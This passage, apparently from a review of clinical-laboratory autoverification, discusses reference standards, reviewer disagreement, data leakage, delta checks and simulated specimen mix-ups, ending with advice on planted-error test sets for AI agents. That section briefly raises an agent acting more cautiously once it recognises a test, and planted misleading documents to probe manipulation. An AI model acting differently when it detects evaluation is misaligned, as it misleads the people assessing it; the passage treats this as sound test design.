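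The software's agreement with each of the seven reviewers ranged from 79% to 88%, and kappa ranged from 0.39 to 0.63. Ünlü Gül and colleagues concluded that the system was valid. However, the software released 12 of the 58 reports that the first reviewer wanted to hold, more than one in five. These possible false releases barely lower the agreement figure because the software and the reviewer both released 243 other reports.

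Kappa doesn't solve this problem, because it treats both kinds of disagreement alike. If the 12 and the 27 in the table changed places, the software would have released 27 of the 73 reports the reviewer wanted to hold. Agreement would still be 88.1% and kappa would still be 0.63. A laboratory needs to report false releases separately, both as a share of the results the software should have held and as a share of those it released.

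The Zhongshan study shows how much can go wrong even as a score improves. A panel drawn from all 20 hospitals judged 20,996 randomly selected reports, with at least two experienced technologists having to agree on each, and would have held 1,808 of them. The researchers compared the panel's decisions with those of three versions of the system. The kappas below were calculated from the study's counts.

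| Version | Pass rate | False releases | False holds | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 49.5% | 203 | 8,997 | 56.2% | 0.13 |
| New limits | 70.6% | 412 | 4,780 | 75.3% | 0.25 |
| New limits and workflow | 73.9% | 442 | 4,119 | 78.3% | 0.28 |

Pass rate, agreement and kappa all improved, but false releases more than doubled. The original system held 89% of the reports that the panel would have held, and the final one held 76%. The new limits caused most of the additional false releases. Software that released every report would have agreed with the panel on 91% of them, more than any of the three versions did, although its kappa would be 0.

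Zhu and colleagues describe the new system's effectiveness as comparable to the old one's. That is generous, but the change may still have been worthwhile. It avoided about 20 false holds for each additional false release, and with 4,878 fewer unnecessary holds, reviewers would have more time for the remaining ones. Whether this was a good trade depends on how dangerous the additional false releases were, and the published counts do not separate harmless anomalies from results that could lead to the wrong treatment.

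A Croatian study, *Verification of automated review, release and reporting of results* (Miler, Nikolac Gabaj and Šimić), attempted that separation. Seven specialists assessed 246,579 results, of which the software had released about 81%. They objected to 45 of the releases and 2,057 of the holds, so they agreed with the software on more than 99% of results. The researchers rated the risk to patients from each of those 45 releases as zero. Agreement may have been so much higher than Hatay's because the rules were better. It may also be because the specialists were asked whether they accepted the software's decision, and people are more likely to accept a decision than to reach the same one independently.

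### How much reviewers disagree

Reviewers also differ from each other. Jin and colleagues criticise comparisons between people and software as subjective and arbitrary, and the Hatay figures support this criticism. One reviewer would have held 33 of the 328 reports and another 95. The same software made between 6 and 45 false releases, depending on which reviewer it was compared with.

This problem appeared early, in the first evaluation of VALAB, the French expert system. *VALAB*, published in 1992, compared the system with seven laboratory experts on 200 abnormal chemistry profiles. The system was more cautious than most of the experts. Its sensitivity, the share of faulty profiles that it held, was 75%, and only one expert did better. Its specificity, the share of acceptable profiles that it released, was 63%, and all seven experts did better.

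For a second evaluation, described in *The Performance of the Knowledge-Based System VALAB Revisited*, Valdiguie, Rogari and colleagues (1996) had each expert judge the reports alone before the group agreed on a consensus. Seven supervisors at a Toulouse hospital disagreed about 57 of 338 chemistry reports (17%), and three pathologists disagreed about 89 of 357 haematology reports. The researchers excluded five haematology reports on which the pathologists never agreed, which made the test slightly easier than real work, where someone has to decide about every report.

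The researchers then adjusted VALAB's rules to fit the consensus and scored it again on the same 338 chemistry reports. This time it held every report that the experts would have held and only one that they would have released. These figures are weak evidence of how VALAB would perform on new reports, because the researchers tested the rules on the same cases they had used to correct them.

VALAB did less well in a trial with 1,675 reports at five other laboratories. It still caught about 98% of the faulty reports, but at four of the laboratories it released only 38.5% of the reports that the staff accepted. It did far worse at the fifth, which handled emergency tests for very ill patients and had no earlier results for comparison. The 19 human reviewers in this trial each caught between 62% and 93% of the faulty reports.

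Years later, an outside group tested the commercial version on 591 haematology reports. Seven experts agreed that 82 needed some revision. VALAB released 24 of those and held 199 reports that the experts found acceptable, according to *Evaluation of the VALAB expert system* (2009). The evaluators proposed asking the manufacturer to modify the system to fit the experts' consensus. The laboratory would need new reports to test a modified version.

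### What happens when the errors are known

All these studies treat the experts' consensus as the truth. In *Evaluation of LabRespond, a new automated validation system*, Oosterhuis (2000) could check that assumption because 163 of the 5,421 results in the test set had been altered on purpose. Nine clinical chemists reviewed the results, as did VALAB and LabRespond. LabRespond is a program that uses statistics to judge whether a patient's results are plausible.

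The best chemist found 71% of the altered results and the worst found 24%. VALAB found 72% and LabRespond 78%. Oosterhuis gives the programs' false-positive rates as 84% and 83%, apparently meaning the share of rejected results that nobody had altered. The chemists' rates ranged from 28% to 87%.

Oosterhuis then scored the programs against the chemists, using the 281 results that at least three of the nine had rejected as the new reference standard. At least 118 of these results had not been altered, although a few may have contained natural errors. VALAB's detection rate stayed at 72%, but LabRespond's fell from 78% to 65%, so the program that had found more of the real errors now scored lower.

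Neither difference between the programs was statistically significant, so the study doesn't establish which was better. It does show that the choice of reference standard can reverse a ranking. A possible reason for the reversal is that LabRespond was significantly better than VALAB at finding abnormal results that had been changed to normal ones. A false normal value is hard to notice because it looks like good news about the patient, and a limit check will pass it too.

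### Learned models scored against reviewers

Researchers have tested learned models in much the same way. *Artificial Neural Network Approach in Laboratory Test Reporting* (2016) describes an early one, a neural network built with data from Dokuz Eylül University in Turkey. A neural network passes its inputs through layers of weighted sums, and training adjusts the weights. The paper reports a sensitivity of 91%, a specificity of 100% and a kappa of 0.950 after three rounds of training.

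Sensitivity and specificity have the opposite meanings here from those they had for VALAB. The network released 91% of the results that the laboratory specialist had approved (its sensitivity) and none that the specialist had refused (its specificity of 100%). The kappa measures its agreement with that specialist beyond chance. Given how much reviewers in Hatay and Toulouse disagreed, a second specialist might have given the network a different score.

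The blood-count model by Srirujee and Chokchaipermpoonphol has a better reference standard. In 96% of the counts that needed review, the analyser's breakdown of white cells differed too much from a manual count. The model therefore mostly had to predict what a second measurement would show, rather than whether a reviewer would release the result.

Even this standard may favour the model. Laboratories usually make manual counts only when something looks suspicious, often because the analyser has raised a flag, and the researchers do not state that every sample was counted manually. If unflagged samples were not, an error in one of them would have been recorded as a correct result. The three inputs that influenced the model most were the analyser's white-cell flags, which could be because the flags are informative or because they determined which samples were counted manually.

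In this study, reducing false releases meant holding more counts unnecessarily. When the researchers tuned the model to miss 2.5% of the counts that needed review instead of 5%, it held 31% of the counts that didn't need review, up from 19%.

### Imitation and correctness

When a model is trained and tested on reviewers' decisions, it gets the best score by copying them, mistakes included. Suppose reviewers miss 30 of every 100 contaminated samples. A model that copies them exactly scores 100% while releasing the same 30 samples, and a model that holds all 100 scores lower because the test counts the 30 extra holds as false. This effect may partly explain LabRespond's fall from 78% to 65%.

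Written rules have the same weakness if staff adjust them until they match the reviewers, as VALAB's developers did. But a rule usually has a reason that people can examine independently of the reviewers' decisions. A consistency rule for potassium and calcium is based on the chemistry of EDTA, and would still be valid if every reviewer missed the pattern. A learned model is based only on past decisions, unless its developers add another source of evidence.

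Imitation can still be useful. If a laboratory is satisfied with its current reviewers, a faithful copy would work faster and without fatigue. Training on the consensus of several reviewers can also remove some individual mistakes. But the copy would be a poor second check on those reviewers, because it would tend to miss the same errors.

*From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment* (Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad, 2026), a review of AI in clinical chemistry, raises a similar objection about language models that recommend laboratory tests. It argues that agreement with experts is not enough, and that studies should also count inappropriate recommendations, unnecessary tests and delayed diagnoses. For autoverification, the equivalents would be wrong results sent out, repeat blood draws and late reports.

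### Leakage and clues from the workflow

A model can also score well because it had information in testing that it would not have in routine use. One cause is leakage, where information from the test cases reaches the model during training. If a patient with leukaemia has twelve blood counts in a year and a developer divides the counts at random, about ten will go into an 80% training set. The model can then do well on the other two because it was trained on very similar counts. Developers can prevent this by putting all of a patient's results in either the training set or the test set. Srirujee and Chokchaipermpoonphol do not say whether they did this.

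Clues from the workflow are harder to remove, because they are in every patient's data. In 2026, researchers at Samsung Medical Center in Seoul described a model for interpreting the plasma metanephrine test, a blood test for rare hormone-producing tumours of the adrenal gland and nearby nerve tissue. The test is very sensitive but gives many false alarms. MLO's *Could machine learning be used as a diagnostic aid?* reports that, of 20,516 adults tested, 19,797 had no such tumour, and 25.2% of those had raised values.

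When the researchers gave the model urine results, kidney function, medication and diagnoses as well as the blood test, its ability to separate patients with and without a tumour rose from 0.81 to 0.91, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. While testing a prototype app after submitting their abstract, they found that most of the improvement came from which data were missing, according to The Pathologist's *ADLM 2026* (2026). Doctors who already suspected a tumour had ordered more follow-up tests, and the model had learned to detect that suspicion from which results were missing.

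Autoverification archives contain many such clues. Technologists often measure a doubtful sample again, so the presence of a second measurement predicts that someone held the first. A model trained on the archive could use this to score very well, but in live use it would have to decide before anyone had repeated the measurement. A developer can check for the problem by training a second model only on which fields are filled in, without their values. If that model also predicts the reviewers' decisions well, the filled-in fields reveal those decisions regardless of the values.

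This problem is worse for agents that read whole patient records. Suppose a doctor wrote the next morning that a high potassium result came from a haemolysed sample. An agent replaying the case could find that note and hold the result because of information that was not available at the time. The tester has to remove everything added to the record after the decision, including corrections to earlier entries.

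Another limit of replay is that an agent may request something nobody did at the time, such as a repeat on a different instrument, and the archive won't contain the result. Rules and fixed models don't have this problem because they need only the stored data. The tester can score the agent's request itself or invent a plausible result, but can't learn from old data what the agent would have done with the real one.

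### Better reference standards

The most convincing reference standard is a fresh measurement. If a patient's potassium is 6.8 and a carefully drawn second sample an hour later gives 4.1, the first result was almost certainly wrong. A fresh measurement is rarely possible when working from stored results. The Hatay researchers acknowledged that they could not remeasure the disputed samples, because the laboratory had analysed and approved them long before.

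Existing repeat tests are not a fair sample of released results, because doctors mostly order them when somebody doubts the first result. An error that nobody suspected therefore usually has no second measurement to reveal it. To count false releases, a laboratory has to retest a random selection of the results its software released, including those that look ordinary.

If the laboratory only needs to know whether a new model is better than the existing rules, it can save effort by retesting only the results on which they disagree. When both release a result or both hold it, they are either both right or both wrong, so these cases cannot change the difference between their error counts. Retesting the disagreements will show which system makes fewer false releases, but not how many wrong results both released.

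A panel of experts is the next best option for faults that a new measurement can't settle. The experts should judge each case separately and without seeing the software's decision, unlike Jin and colleagues' reviewers. The study should also publish how often they disagreed before reaching a consensus. If two experts agree on only 85% of reports, a model that agrees with one of them on 98% has probably learned that person's habits.

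*Clinical Validation and Post-Implementation Performance Monitoring of a Neural Network-Assisted Approach* describes a neural network that helps laboratory staff search for remaining cancer cells in leukaemia testing. Three senior staff who had not taken part in the original reviews reanalysed 84 negative cases. They confirmed 83 and found one missed cancer. From this, the laboratory concluded with 95% confidence that at least 95% of its negative reports were correct.

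That would be a low standard for autoverification. By the same formula as for repeated runs, a laboratory would need 2,995 randomly chosen releases with no errors to show that fewer than one release in 1,000 is false. It could check more of the risky results and fewer of the routine ones if it weighted the counts accordingly.

**Later dates and other hospitals.** Developers can avoid VALAB's circular test by setting limits on data from one period and testing them on data from a later one. At a cancer hospital in Beijing, Yan, Zhang and colleagues adjusted their rules on 121,123 samples from 2016 and tested the final version on 140,113 specimens from 2018 (*Establishing and validating of an laboratory information system‐based auto‐verification system*, 2019).

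*Validation Study on Auto Verification Rules for Routine Coagulation Tests* (Miao, Jiang and colleagues, 2027), an article released ahead of its issue date, describes four such rounds at Peking University First Hospital, each using new samples to test the hospital's coagulation rules. In the first round, some results for D-dimer and a related clotting marker matched no rule and got no flag. These results would have gone out unchecked if the laboratory system had been set to release unflagged results. The second round showed that D-dimer results passed too easily when the patient had no earlier result. The third showed that a pointless lower limit was holding normal results.

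In the last round, the software held all 3,146 samples that technicians would have held, and 2,321 that they would have released. It released the other 4,917 of the 10,384 samples, or 47%. The pass rate of 69.70% given in the paper is the share that the technicians passed. The lack of false releases among so many samples is good evidence that the rules caught what the technicians caught, but the count would not include errors that both missed.

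Data from another hospital can show whether a model depends on local habits, but only if the hospitals differ. The 20 hospitals in the Zhongshan study all used the same instruments and reagents, so a model that does well there may still fail at a hospital with different instruments. *EFLM checklist for the assessment of AI/ML studies in laboratory medicine* (Carobene, Cadamuro and colleagues), written for the European federation of laboratory medicine, asks researchers to describe how similar the outside data are to the training data, including test definitions and units, sample handling, instruments, and how common the outcome is.

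## Delta checks and experiments with simulated specimen mix-ups

A laboratory that plants errors in its own stored data knows which results are wrong without asking reviewers or drawing more blood. Oosterhuis used this method to test two programs and nine chemists. Most other laboratory studies that planted errors have simulated specimen mix-ups, and the earliest of these tested the delta check.

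### How a delta check works

Nosanchuk and Gottmann proposed the delta check in 1974 as a way to find misidentified specimens, according to *Application and optimization of reference change values for Delta Checks*. The software compares each new result with the patient's last result for the same test, if that one is recent enough. It holds the new result if the change exceeds a limit.

Laboratories calculate the change in several ways. In the earlier example, Sample B had a potassium of 5.6 mmol/L, up from 4.9 in the previous day's sample. Suppose the two samples were taken 12 hours apart.

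| Form | Calculation | Sample B |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute change | new − old | 0.7 mmol/L |
| Percentage change | (new − old) / old × 100 | 14.3% |
| Rate of change | (new − old) / time | 1.4 mmol/L per day |
| Percentage rate | percentage change / time | 28.6% per day |

An absolute limit suits sodium, which varies little between patients. Creatinine, a waste product that the kidneys remove, can be several times higher in a patient with kidney disease, so the same absolute change may be alarming in one patient and trivial in another. A percentage limit allows for this. Lecture slides from ARUP, a US reference laboratory, combine both forms for urea nitrogen, another waste product, with a limit of 10 mg/dL for values below 50 mg/dL and 20% for values above.

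A rate of change accounts for the time between samples, but it exaggerates small differences over short intervals. If potassium differs by 0.2 mmol/L between two samples taken an hour apart, the rate is 4.8 mmol/L per day.

The laboratory also has to choose a time window, the maximum age of the earlier result. The ARUP slides give two days for urea nitrogen and three for sodium, while Zhongshan Hospital used three months. A patient's health changes less over a short window, so a large difference is more suspicious. But fewer patients have an earlier result within a short window, and the delta check can't be run for the rest.

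### Setting the limit

One way to set the limit is to calculate how much two results from a stable person would differ by chance. This is the reference change value:

RCV = √2 × Z × √(CVa² + CVi²)

CVa is the analytical variation, the scatter in repeated measurements of the same sample. CVi is the within-person variation, the natural fluctuation around a person's usual level. Both are standard deviations, expressed as a percentage of the mean. The squares of independent standard deviations add, so the combined variation of a single result is √(CVa² + CVi²). The factor √2 appears because the check compares two results, each with its own scatter. Z sets the confidence level and is 1.96 for 95%.

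With 2% analytical and 4% within-person variation, a single result varies by √(4 + 16) = 4.47%. Multiplying by √2 and 1.96 gives a limit of 12.4%.

Even in a stable patient, 5% of comparisons will exceed this limit. If a laboratory applied such limits to 20 independent tests, 64% of stable patients would trigger at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95²⁰). Raising Z to 2.58, for 99% confidence, widens the limit to 16.3% and reduces that share to 18%.

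Hospital patients are rarely stable. They receive intravenous fluids, drugs and dialysis, and the ARUP slides attribute more than 75% of delta-check alerts to real changes in the patient's condition. Some laboratories therefore base their limits on the changes they observe. Castro-Castro and Sánchez-Navarro (2021), in *Estimation of change limits (deltacheck) in clinical laboratory*, set limits for 19 tests at the 5th and 95th percentiles of the changes between each patient's successive results, as Zhongshan Hospital did.

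Neither method accounts for how much people differ from each other, which determines whether a mix-up will be visible. Mean cell volume, the average size of the red blood cells, is useful because it stays fairly constant in one person but varies between people. *Analyte Importance Analysis in Machine Learning-Based Detection of Wrong-Blood-in-Tube Errors* (Sürmeli, Staritzbichler and colleagues, 2025) used German hospital data in which mean cell volume had a standard deviation of 7.4 femtolitres. If the values follow a bell curve, two randomly chosen samples will differ by more than 5 femtolitres, the limit in the ARUP slides, about 63% of the time.

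### Swapping results on purpose

The first evaluations counted the real errors that delta checks found. Ladenson's *Patients as their own controls* (1975) described 22 months of computerised delta checks in a 1,200-bed hospital, which revealed that misidentified specimens were a serious problem. In *An evaluation of the detection capacity of a computer-assisted real-time delta check* (1979), Sher reviewed a month's 1,403 alerts. The patient's condition could not explain 55 of them, and 23 of those 55 were laboratory errors.

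Such studies show how many alarms are real, but not how many mix-ups trigger no alarm, because nobody investigates those samples. Sheiner, Wheeler and Moore addressed this in 1979 by putting errors into stored data. Ovens and Naugler (2012), in *How useful are delta checks in the 21st century?*, used the same approach with about 8,000 pairs of results for each of five tests. Each pair came from a hospital patient in Calgary, Canada, who had the same test twice within 96 hours.

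Their program picked 1% of the pairs at random, exchanged the second results between patients and recorded the swaps. They then ran six published delta checks on the data and counted how many swaps each check detected and how many correct results it flagged. They repeated the procedure ten times because a single random draw might have produced swaps that were unusually easy or hard to detect.

Whether a delta check can detect a specimen mix-up depends on which test it compares. Suppose one patient's sodium went from 138 to 139 mmol/L and another's from 141 to 140. If their second specimens are swapped, the values appear to go from 138 to 140 and from 141 to 139, and no sensible limit would catch either change. If their creatinine went from 60 to 62 µmol/L and from 210 to 205, the same swap produces apparent changes from 60 to 205 and from 210 to 62, which are easy to detect.

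The table shows the Calgary results for checks on the absolute change. The last column applies them to a laboratory where 1 sample in 1,000 is mixed up.

| Test | Limit | Swaps detected | Correct results passed | Share of alarms that would be real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Potassium | 1.4 mmol/L | 10.2% | 98.5% | 0.7% |
| Sodium | 7 mmol/L | 20.4% | 97.4% | 0.8% |
| Chloride | 10 mmol/L | 16.8% | 97.2% | 0.6% |
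| Bicarbonate | 7 mmol/L | 16.6% | 98.0% | 0.8% |
| Creatinine | 11 µmol/L (misprinted as mmol/L) | 77.7% | 69.2% | 0.3% |

Ovens and Naugler explain that the body keeps sodium, potassium and similar substances within a narrow range, so different patients have similar results. Creatinine depends on muscle mass and kidney function, which vary more from patient to patient. But creatinine also changes a lot within a sick patient, and the creatinine check flagged almost a third of the correct results.

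The paper's more favourable estimate, that 12.1% of alarms from the best check would be real at the same mix-up rate, combines the 82.8% sensitivity of a creatinine check with the 99.4% specificity of a sodium check. No single check achieved both. The creatinine check flagged half of all correct results, so only about 0.2% of its alarms would be real.

Other simulations also found large differences between tests. ADLM's advice on delta limits cites a 2011 study by Strathmann, Baird and Hoffman, who compared pairs of specimens from the same patient with pairs from different patients. Mean cell volume produced the fewest false alarms and the highest share of real alarms. The potassium limits their laboratory had previously chosen by "best guess" would have caught very few mix-ups. Limits also performed differently in the study's two groups of inpatients. ADLM says, for example, that delta checks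 on haematocrit, the proportion of blood made up of red cells, work poorly in hospitals that specialise in cancer or transplants.

Delta checks performed no better in children. *Optimized Delta Check Rules for Detecting Misidentified Specimens in Children* reports on 57 tests whose results the researchers shuffled between patients. The rules' accuracy ranged from 0.50, equal to chance, to 0.81.

### Why most alarms are false

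Even a much better check would raise mostly false alarms, because mix-ups are rare. Suppose a check catches 80% of mix-ups and passes 98% of correct samples, and that 1 sample in 1,000 is a mix-up. In 100,000 samples, the results would be:

| | Mix-up | Correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 80 | 1,998 | 2,078 |
| No alarm | 20 | 97,902 | 97,922 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Of the 2,078 alarms, 80 are real, or about 4%. For half of the alarms to be real, the check would have to pass 99.92% of correct samples. The same check would look excellent in a simulation where half of the samples are swapped, because 98% of its alarms would be real.

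The true mix-up rate is uncertain. Farrell's *Decision support or autonomous artificial intelligence?* (2022) gives a range of 1 in 1,300 to 1 in 3,500 specimens, but many mix-ups go unnoticed. In *How many mislabelled samples go unidentified?* (2024), Raymond, Dell'Osso and colleagues looked for these by blood-grouping several specimens labelled with the same patient's name. If the groups differ, at least one specimen is from someone else. They found 3.17 hidden mix-ups per 1,000 specimens, nearly three times the 1.15 per 1,000 that the laboratory had noticed.

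With the check described above, about 1% of alarms would be real at the lowest of these rates and 11% at the rate of hidden mix-ups. Figures from practice are closer to 1%. In Sher's month of alerts, 1.6% were due to laboratory errors of any kind, and Wang and Li cite reports in which about 0.3% of alerts came from misidentified specimens.

A check can be useful even if most of its alarms are false. In the example, staff investigate 26 alarms for each mix-up they find. If each alarm takes five minutes, it takes just over two hours to stop a patient from being treated on the basis of someone else's blood results. Matthew Rosenbaum of Massachusetts General Hospital pointed out in a paper quoted by G2 Intelligence that, with mix-ups in 1 in 1,000 specimens, a large hospital that tests a million specimens a year might report 1,000 sets of wrong results. But staff who see 25 false alarms for every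 real one may stop investigating properly.

### Models that read many tests at once

A mix-up changes every result from the tube. Each change may be small enough to pass its own delta check even if the combination is very unlikely in one person. Bleeding, for example, lowers haemoglobin within hours but has little immediate effect on red cell size. If both change sharply overnight in a patient who has had no transfusion, a mix-up becomes more likely.

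Rosenbaum and Baron (2018) trained models to recognise such combinations. They took patients who had had the same 11 tests twice within 36 hours and switched some of the later results between patients, as described in the review *Machine Learning for Patient-Based Real-Time Quality Control (PBRTQC)*. Their best model had an AUC of 0.97, meaning there was a 97% probability that it would give a randomly chosen mix-up a higher risk score than a randomly chosen correct sample.

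Ovens and Naugler found that combining delta checks added little to a delta check on creatinine alone. That may be because they combined checks with fixed limits on only five tests, and the results of four of those tests hardly differ between patients. A learned model can also use the size of each change, so it can flag a specimen when several changes are just below their limits.

Blood counts have proved especially informative. Sürmeli and colleagues trained models on every combination of nine blood-count measurements. The model using only mean cell volume classified 83% of pairs correctly. Adding the variation in red-cell size raised accuracy to 89%, and using all nine measurements raised it to 94%, with little improvement beyond six.

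Several other groups have published models of this kind. Zhou, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *A highly accurate delta check method using deep learning*, used 22 blood-count items. Farrell and Giannoutsos (2022), in *Machine learning models outperform manual result review*, compared eight types of model on blood counts. The ADLM podcast *A multianalyte machine learning model to detect wrong blood* discusses a model for children developed at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia. The table compares their results on simulated mix-ups and again gives the share of alarms that would be real if 1 sample in 1,000 were a mix-up.

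| Model | Tests read | Mix-ups detected | Correct samples passed | Share of alarms that would be real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | blood count | 92.9% | 93.3% | 1.4% |
| Farrell (2022) | six chemistry tests | 90.6% | 94.5% | 1.6% |
| Philadelphia model | blood count | 96.9% | 97.4% | 3.6% |
| Farrell and Giannoutsos | blood count | 99.2% | 98.9% | 8.3% |

These models detect far more mix-ups than single delta checks, but more than nine in ten of their alarms would still be false. The figures come from different hospitals and simulations, so they don't provide a reliable ranking.

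Learned models outperformed conventional delta checks by a smaller margin on tumour markers, substances in the blood that help doctors monitor a cancer. Wang and Li describe a study that trained models on nearly 400,000 results and tested them on another 215,000 from several centres. The models' AUC was 0.83 to 0.90, compared with 0.70 to 0.82 for the delta checks.

In *A Machine Learning Model for the Routine Detection of "Wrong Blood …" Errors* (2023), Farrell and colleagues looked for real mix-ups by running a model on 38,187 routine blood counts over 22 weeks and following up the five most suspicious samples each week. Of these 110 samples, 12 were mix-ups that the laboratory's usual procedures had missed.

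That is 11% of the samples they followed up, a much higher yield than ordinary delta checks have in practice. This yield doesn't measure how many mix-ups the model missed. If the hidden rate were 3.17 per 1,000, as Raymond and colleagues estimated elsewhere, the 38,187 counts would have contained about 120 mix-ups.

### How well people spot mix-ups

Simulated mix-ups can also test the people who review held results. In Farrell's *Identifying mislabelled samples* (2021), laboratory staff classified 77.8% of samples correctly. The best model, a neural network, reached 92.1%, and even a simple decision tree reached 86.5%.

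Farrell's 2022 study then tested whether staff did better with the model's help. The fifty-one volunteers came from public hospital laboratories in New South Wales and had a median of ten years' experience checking results. Each judged ten cases. They saw the patient's age and sex, the current and previous results for six chemistry tests, and the model's prediction with its confidence. Farrell had told them the model was about 92% accurate.

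With this help, the volunteers were right in 81.2% of cases, not significantly better than staff without it. The model alone was right in 92.5%. Judging by the published figures, the volunteers corrected 8 of the model's 38 mistakes but overruled 66 of its correct predictions. They did worse than the model even on the cases where it was least confident, and more experienced volunteers did no better.

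The conditions were somewhat unfair to the volunteers. Half of the cases were mix-ups, whereas almost none are in real work, and the volunteers could not look at the tube, telephone the ward or ask for a new sample. Farrell also suggests that some may have been competing with the model. Still, a laboratory can't assume that showing reviewers a model's prediction will lead them to correct its mistakes. To add much, a reviewer needs information beyond the numbers the model used, such as the blood group.

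### Contamination with intravenous fluid

Researchers can simulate contamination too. *Identification of IV fluid contamination in complete blood counts* (Maucione, McLamb and colleagues, 2026) presents the learned models mentioned earlier for detecting drip fluid in blood counts. The fluid dilutes everything in the tube by the same proportion. If 13% of the sample is fluid, a haemoglobin of 8.0 g/dL reads as about 7.0, a common threshold for a transfusion.

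The researchers altered half of their training data to simulate dilution, using a calculation they had checked by diluting real blood in the laboratory. They trained one model for Utah on about 278,000 sets of results and another for Washington University on about 946,000. Each set consisted of a blood count and the patient's counts before and after it, because counts typically drop in a contaminated sample and recover in the next one.

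They then tested the models on 1,000 randomly selected real sets from each institution, which experts had labelled. The AUC fell slightly, from 0.98 to 0.99 on simulated contamination to 0.96 to 0.97 on the real sets. The area under the precision-recall curve fell much more, from 0.99 to 0.72 in Utah and 0.62 at Washington University. This score reflects the share of alarms that are real, so it falls when errors are rare. Half of the simulated sets were contaminated, compared with about one in twenty of the real ones. This lower base rate probably explains most of the drop, rather than a difference between simulated and real contamination.

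The researchers set the alarm threshold so that about 80% of alarms would be real. At that threshold, the models found only 40% of the contaminated counts in Utah and 35% at Washington University. The models' estimate that about 2% of inpatient counts are contaminated is therefore probably too low. An earlier expert review by the same group found about 4%.

Expert labels can be wrong, so the team looked for independent evidence. Nurses often fill a tube for chemistry tests when they fill the one for the blood count. Of 4,143 chemistry panels drawn within five minutes of a blood count with substantial predicted contamination, 82% also appeared contaminated. A different model judged the chemistry panels from different measurements, so it is unlikely that most of the alarms were artefacts of the blood count.

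These models can't be used to decide whether to release a result, because they need the patient's next blood count. Only about 55% of their alarms were real when a patient had received a transfusion between the two counts, since a transfusion produces a similar recovery. Maucione and colleagues propose developing a model that uses only the data available at the time and testing it silently on live samples. Staff could confirm its alarms with further measurements, for example by looking for a very high glucose level if the suspected fluid contains sugar.

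### Where simulated errors fall short

Planted errors give a laboratory a reference standard that doesn't depend on anyone's judgement. Testing with them requires only the system's decisions, so it works equally well for written rules, neural networks and human reviewers. A laboratory can also simulate thousands of cases of an error that it might confirm only a few times a year. Castro-Castro and Sánchez-Navarro, by comparison, had 43 erroneous reports to test their limits on. For learned models, planted errors are therefore a better test than agreement with reviewers, provided that the simulated errors resemble real ones.

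Random swaps do not always resemble real mix-ups. A program that draws from a whole hospital may swap the results of a newborn and a dialysis patient, which is easy to detect. Real mix-ups often involve patients who are near each other and may have similar conditions. HSIB, a UK body that investigated patient safety incidents, described one in a maternity unit. The laboratory received two sets of tubes labelled with Patient A's details, but one set came with Patient B's request form and contained Patient B's blood. Patient A had two sets of samples under her name and Patient B had none, so the error was not a swap.

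Sürmeli and colleagues made their simulation more realistic by swapping results only between patients on the same ward within 24 hours. If mix-ups occurred in 0.5% of samples, their best models would detect 80% of them, and 16–19% of alarms would be real mix-ups. The researchers think that percentage may be too low for routine use.

Simulations also cover only the errors that someone thought of. IVTEAM's *Wrong blood in tube error* summarises a study of 331 real mix-ups at 36 centres in 11 countries. The causes included protocol violations, gaps in knowledge and slips. A nurse may mislabel just one tube, so that the blood count is wrong but the chemistry results are right. The wrong sample may also be the earlier one, so that a delta check flags the correct sample that follows it. Most simulations replace only the later results, so they never test this last case.

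Patients without an earlier result are usually missing from these studies too. In Maucione and colleagues' data, only 38% of Utah's blood counts and 46% of Washington University's had both neighbouring counts that the models needed. A detection rate from such a study doesn't apply to the patients it left out.

A learned model may detect traces of the simulation instead of the error. Suppose a program simulates dilution by multiplying a haemoglobin of 9.7 by 0.87 and stores the answer as 8.439, while real results have one decimal place. The model could then identify every planted error by counting decimals, and would detect no real contamination. Written delta checks are unlikely to have this problem, because nobody would write a rule about decimal places. Developers can prevent it by running the unaltered results through the same program, multiplying them by 1 and rounding them the same way.

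The stored data also contain real mix-ups that nobody noticed, and the test counts these as correct samples. Ovens and Naugler planted errors in 1% of their pairs because that was more than any reasonable estimate of the errors already there. The hidden errors matter more for a very accurate model. If 3 in 1,000 of the samples counted as correct are really mix-ups, a model that makes no mistakes will flag those 3 and score only 99.7% on that group.

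The best check on a simulation is to compare performance on simulated and real errors. Researchers in Spain tested a model on two outside groups of 800 and 460 samples, in which 5% were mix-ups, half of them real and half simulated. The model detected at least 90% of the mix-ups and passed 98–99% of the correct samples. This is encouraging, but the two groups together contained only about 30 real mix-ups. Somebody had already noticed these, so they were probably easier to detect than mix-ups that go unnoticed.

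### A planted-error test set for an agent

An agent can be tested in the same way, but it reads much more than a row of numbers. If a tester swaps two patients' potassium results but leaves the ward notes alone, a note that quotes the original value will reveal the swap. The tester must change every copy of the result and, as in any replay, remove later entries, but should keep clues that would exist in a real mix-up. In the maternity case, the mismatch between the tubes and the request form was such a clue, and a good agent should find it.

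The agent should not be able to tell which cases are planted. Patient names such as "Test A" or an error in every second case would reveal the test, and the agent might then be more cautious than usual. The tester can avoid this by mixing a few altered cases with many unaltered ones and running each in a separate session. The test should run in a copy of the record system so that no planted result can reach a real patient.

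The set also needs several types of error, and the laboratory should report the detection rate for each. An overall rate of 90% could mean that the agent catches every swapped blood count and misses every contaminated potassium sample. A useful set might include the following:

- a swap between two patients on the same ward
- a single mislabelled tube, with the rest of the set correct
- a mix-up in the earlier sample rather than the new one
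- dilution with salt solution or with sugar solution
- EDTA in a potassium sample
- a missing or unfamiliar message from the analyser

If an agent catches all of 59 independent cases of one type, the laboratory can be 95% confident that it catches at least 95% of such cases. Testing all seven types in this list, counting the two fluids separately, would take 413 cases. The set also needs several thousand correct samples, including some with large but real changes, such as a fall in potassium after dialysis. Without correct samples, an agent that held everything would get a perfect score. Misleading documents planted in the record test separately whether someone can manipulate the agent.

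Each round of testing needs fresh cases, because developers will probably adjust the agent to catch the ones it missed, as VALAB's developers did. A language model's training data may also include published test sets. Sürmeli and colleagues and Maucione and colleagues have put their data online, which helps other researchers but makes those cases unsuitable as a hidden test. A laboratory can generate new swaps automatically from each month's results, but cases that require changes to notes and request forms take more work.

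Someone outside the development team should also devise at least one new type of error for each round and keep it secret until the test ends. Past incidents are a good source of ideas because they include errors that few testers would have thought to plant beforehand, such as the haemolysis message in the wrong format that Mayo encountered after replacing its instrument.

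## Experiments with language-model agents in clinical records

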